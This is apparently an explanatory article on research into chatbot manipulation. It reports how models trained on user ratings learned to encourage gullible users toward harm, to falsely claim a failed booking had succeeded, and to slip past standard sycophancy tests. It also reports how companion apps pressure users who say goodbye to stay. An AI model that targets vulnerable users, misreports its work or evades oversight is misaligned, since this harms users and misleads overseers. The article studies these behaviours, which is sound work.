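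Blank and colleagues checked this by swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better. This part of the data produced a model that gave way 35 per cent of the time with the original labels and 0.6 per cent of the time with the swapped labels. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not help, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole data set.

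This comes close to the comparison in which the reward doesn't depend on the influence, and the behaviour rose anyway. Similarly, some parasites make their hosts take more risks only because selection favours a greater energy drain. The GPT-4o update may be a case of direct selection, if the added ratings rewarded agreement. So the same behaviour can have different histories in different models, and observing it in a chatbot isn't enough to tell which one applies.

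### Singling out users who can be influenced

If a company trains on its users' ratings, a model could also learn which users to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, first posted in November 2024, five months before OpenAI's update. Other language models played the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, and rated its answers. The researchers trained Llama on the ratings, collected new ones and repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

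In one setting tested by Williams and colleagues, simulated users described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and wanted encouragement. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users reward it and gave these users a background suggesting that they were gullible. The trained model encouraged them and gave the rest sound advice. It treated two almost identical users differently when only the description of their character changed. The targeting still appeared when the descriptions didn't present the users who rewarded encouragement as gullible.

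The model used the tactic on the 2 per cent of users with whom it works and left the other 98 per cent alone, which is a very good fit to a purpose. If training had merely weakened the model's safety habits, the damage should have appeared with all users.

In an experiment on booking tickets, the booking tool failed, users could not see this, and the model got poor ratings when it admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model learned to talk users out of the trip. The two behaviours have little in common except that both avoid a bad rating, so the ratings probably shaped both.

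Whether the model was rewarded for the influence itself depends on the setting. The users with temptations already wanted encouragement, so the model earned its rating by agreeing, whatever effect this had on them. In another setting, users were undecided about something risky, such as whether to start smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. The model therefore got higher ratings by changing what people did, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks. This is selected influence in the strict sense, but the researchers had built the reward for it into the simulation, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

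Similar behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the first model, and in preliminary tests with a different training method. These results are weak evidence of convergence because the rewards came from the same kind of simulated user.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected almost none of this. When 2 per cent of the users were gullible, the model's test scores were the same as before training. A test on 100 randomly chosen users would include no gullible ones 13 per cent of the time, and there is no reason to expect any in an ordinary test. Biologists can similarly miss an effect when they average over hosts that a parasite affects differently.

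Some experiments have since used real people instead of simulated users. Williams and colleagues cite research by Jiaxin Wen and others in which preference training led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta rewarded a chatbot for replies that users were likely to mark with a heart. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers broke the results down by topic, not by how easily users could be influenced, so they could have missed the kind of targeting seen in the simulation.

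### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Some apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

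Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were classed as manipulative. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none in 200 replies, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5 per cent. Flourish is a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, and it had no advertisements or paid extras at the time.

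De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4, said goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 people read a single exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

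| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| The chatbot will suffer if the user leaves | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| A hint that the user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
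| Physical restraint, in words | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did. The hint worked best, keeping people for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after the neutral reply. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back because they were angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message, 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that counts messages as engagement would include these.

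The tactics therefore bring a gain that a company might reward, but the mix in the apps doesn't fit that explanation well. If training or product testing had selected replies for keeping users in the chat, the most effective tactic should be the most common, but the order is nearly reversed. The hint held people longest and did not make them keener to leave the app, yet it made up only 16 per cent of the manipulative replies. Pleas about the chatbot's suffering were more common, although they added fewer messages and put people off. There may not have been time for selection to improve the mix, or the apps' users may respond differently from people in an experiment. But the pattern doesn't support the idea that companies have finely tuned these replies to prolong conversations.

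The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. An appeal to stay would be useful when a user says goodbye, and users did so in 12 to 23 per cent of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined. But they analysed only the replies to farewells. A character that is clingy throughout a conversation will also be clingy at the end, so researchers would need to compare these replies with the same character's replies to ordinary remarks.

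Flourish fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but it is only one app and differs from the others in many ways. Its developers may have told the model to be a supportive coach. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the appeals come from training, from the developers' instructions or from side effects of fine-tuning. If a developer instructed the model to discourage users from leaving, that would explain the result without selection.

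Outsiders can rarely check what a company rewarded. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, notes that the platforms rarely disclose their reward structures. The study infers the reward that would best explain the chatbots' behaviour in real conversations. This can describe what a chatbot acts as if it were maximising, but it can't establish that anyone rewarded it. Similarly, a parasitologist who inferred what a hairworm needs from a cricket's leap would not have shown that selection favoured the leap.

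The experiment at Meta shows how much depends on the exact signal. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first one. Rewarding the chatbot for users' affection made it quicker to end conversations, the opposite of an appeal to stay. This happened because users tend to give hearts as a friendly conversation closes, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot started to say goodbye even when nobody was leaving. The graded weights make it very likely that the reward caused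 the change, but a goodbye may do nothing to make a user fonder of the chatbot.

### Copying from human text

Human writing is an obvious source for chatbots' appeals to stay. Lovers in novels beg each other not to go, and people who write role-play online describe a character seizing someone's arm. Four of the apps let users choose from a range of chatbots. Two of these, PolyBuzz and Talkie, had the highest rates of manipulation, but the other two, Character.ai and Chai, had lower rates than Replika, which offers a single companion. A model that imitates fiction would produce such replies even if it were never rewarded for keeping users. Imitation would not favour the tactics that work best, so it explains the lopsided mix of tactics better than selection does.

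Copying and selection can also act one after the other. A model may learn an appeal from fiction, and training on longer conversations may then make it more frequent, just as selection can strengthen a by-product of infection. The four comparisons would show how much each process contributed, but researchers have run them for only some behaviours.

| Comparison | Sycophancy | Singling out users | Appeals to stay |
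|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | Yes, with mixed results | Yes | No |
| Reward that ignores the influence | Roughly, in OLMo 3 | Partly, by removing harmful conversations | No |
| Different amounts of reward | Yes, by choosing among more answers | Only different shares of gullible users | No |
| Users on whom the tactic does not pay | Only prompts where the reward favours correction | Yes, in simulation | No |

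A developer could run all four comparisons for appeals to stay in one experiment with simulated users. The developer would start with a single companion model with fixed instructions and record how often it pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye. Some copies would then be trained with a reward for longer conversations, and the weight on that reward would vary between copies. Other copies would get the same reward only for minutes before the first goodbye, so they would still gain from being good company but not from appeals to stay. Some simulated users would always leave right after saying goodbye, whatever the chatbot replied.

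If the appeals came from fiction, the original model would already make them about as often as its trained copies. If they increased equally in both sets of copies, they would be a correlated response, perhaps to a warmer or more dramatic style. If training selected them directly, they would increase mainly in the copies rewarded for minutes after the goodbye, and would become more frequent as the weight on those minutes rose. The model would also stop trying them on users who always leave, and would shift towards the hint if the simulated users responded as the participants did.
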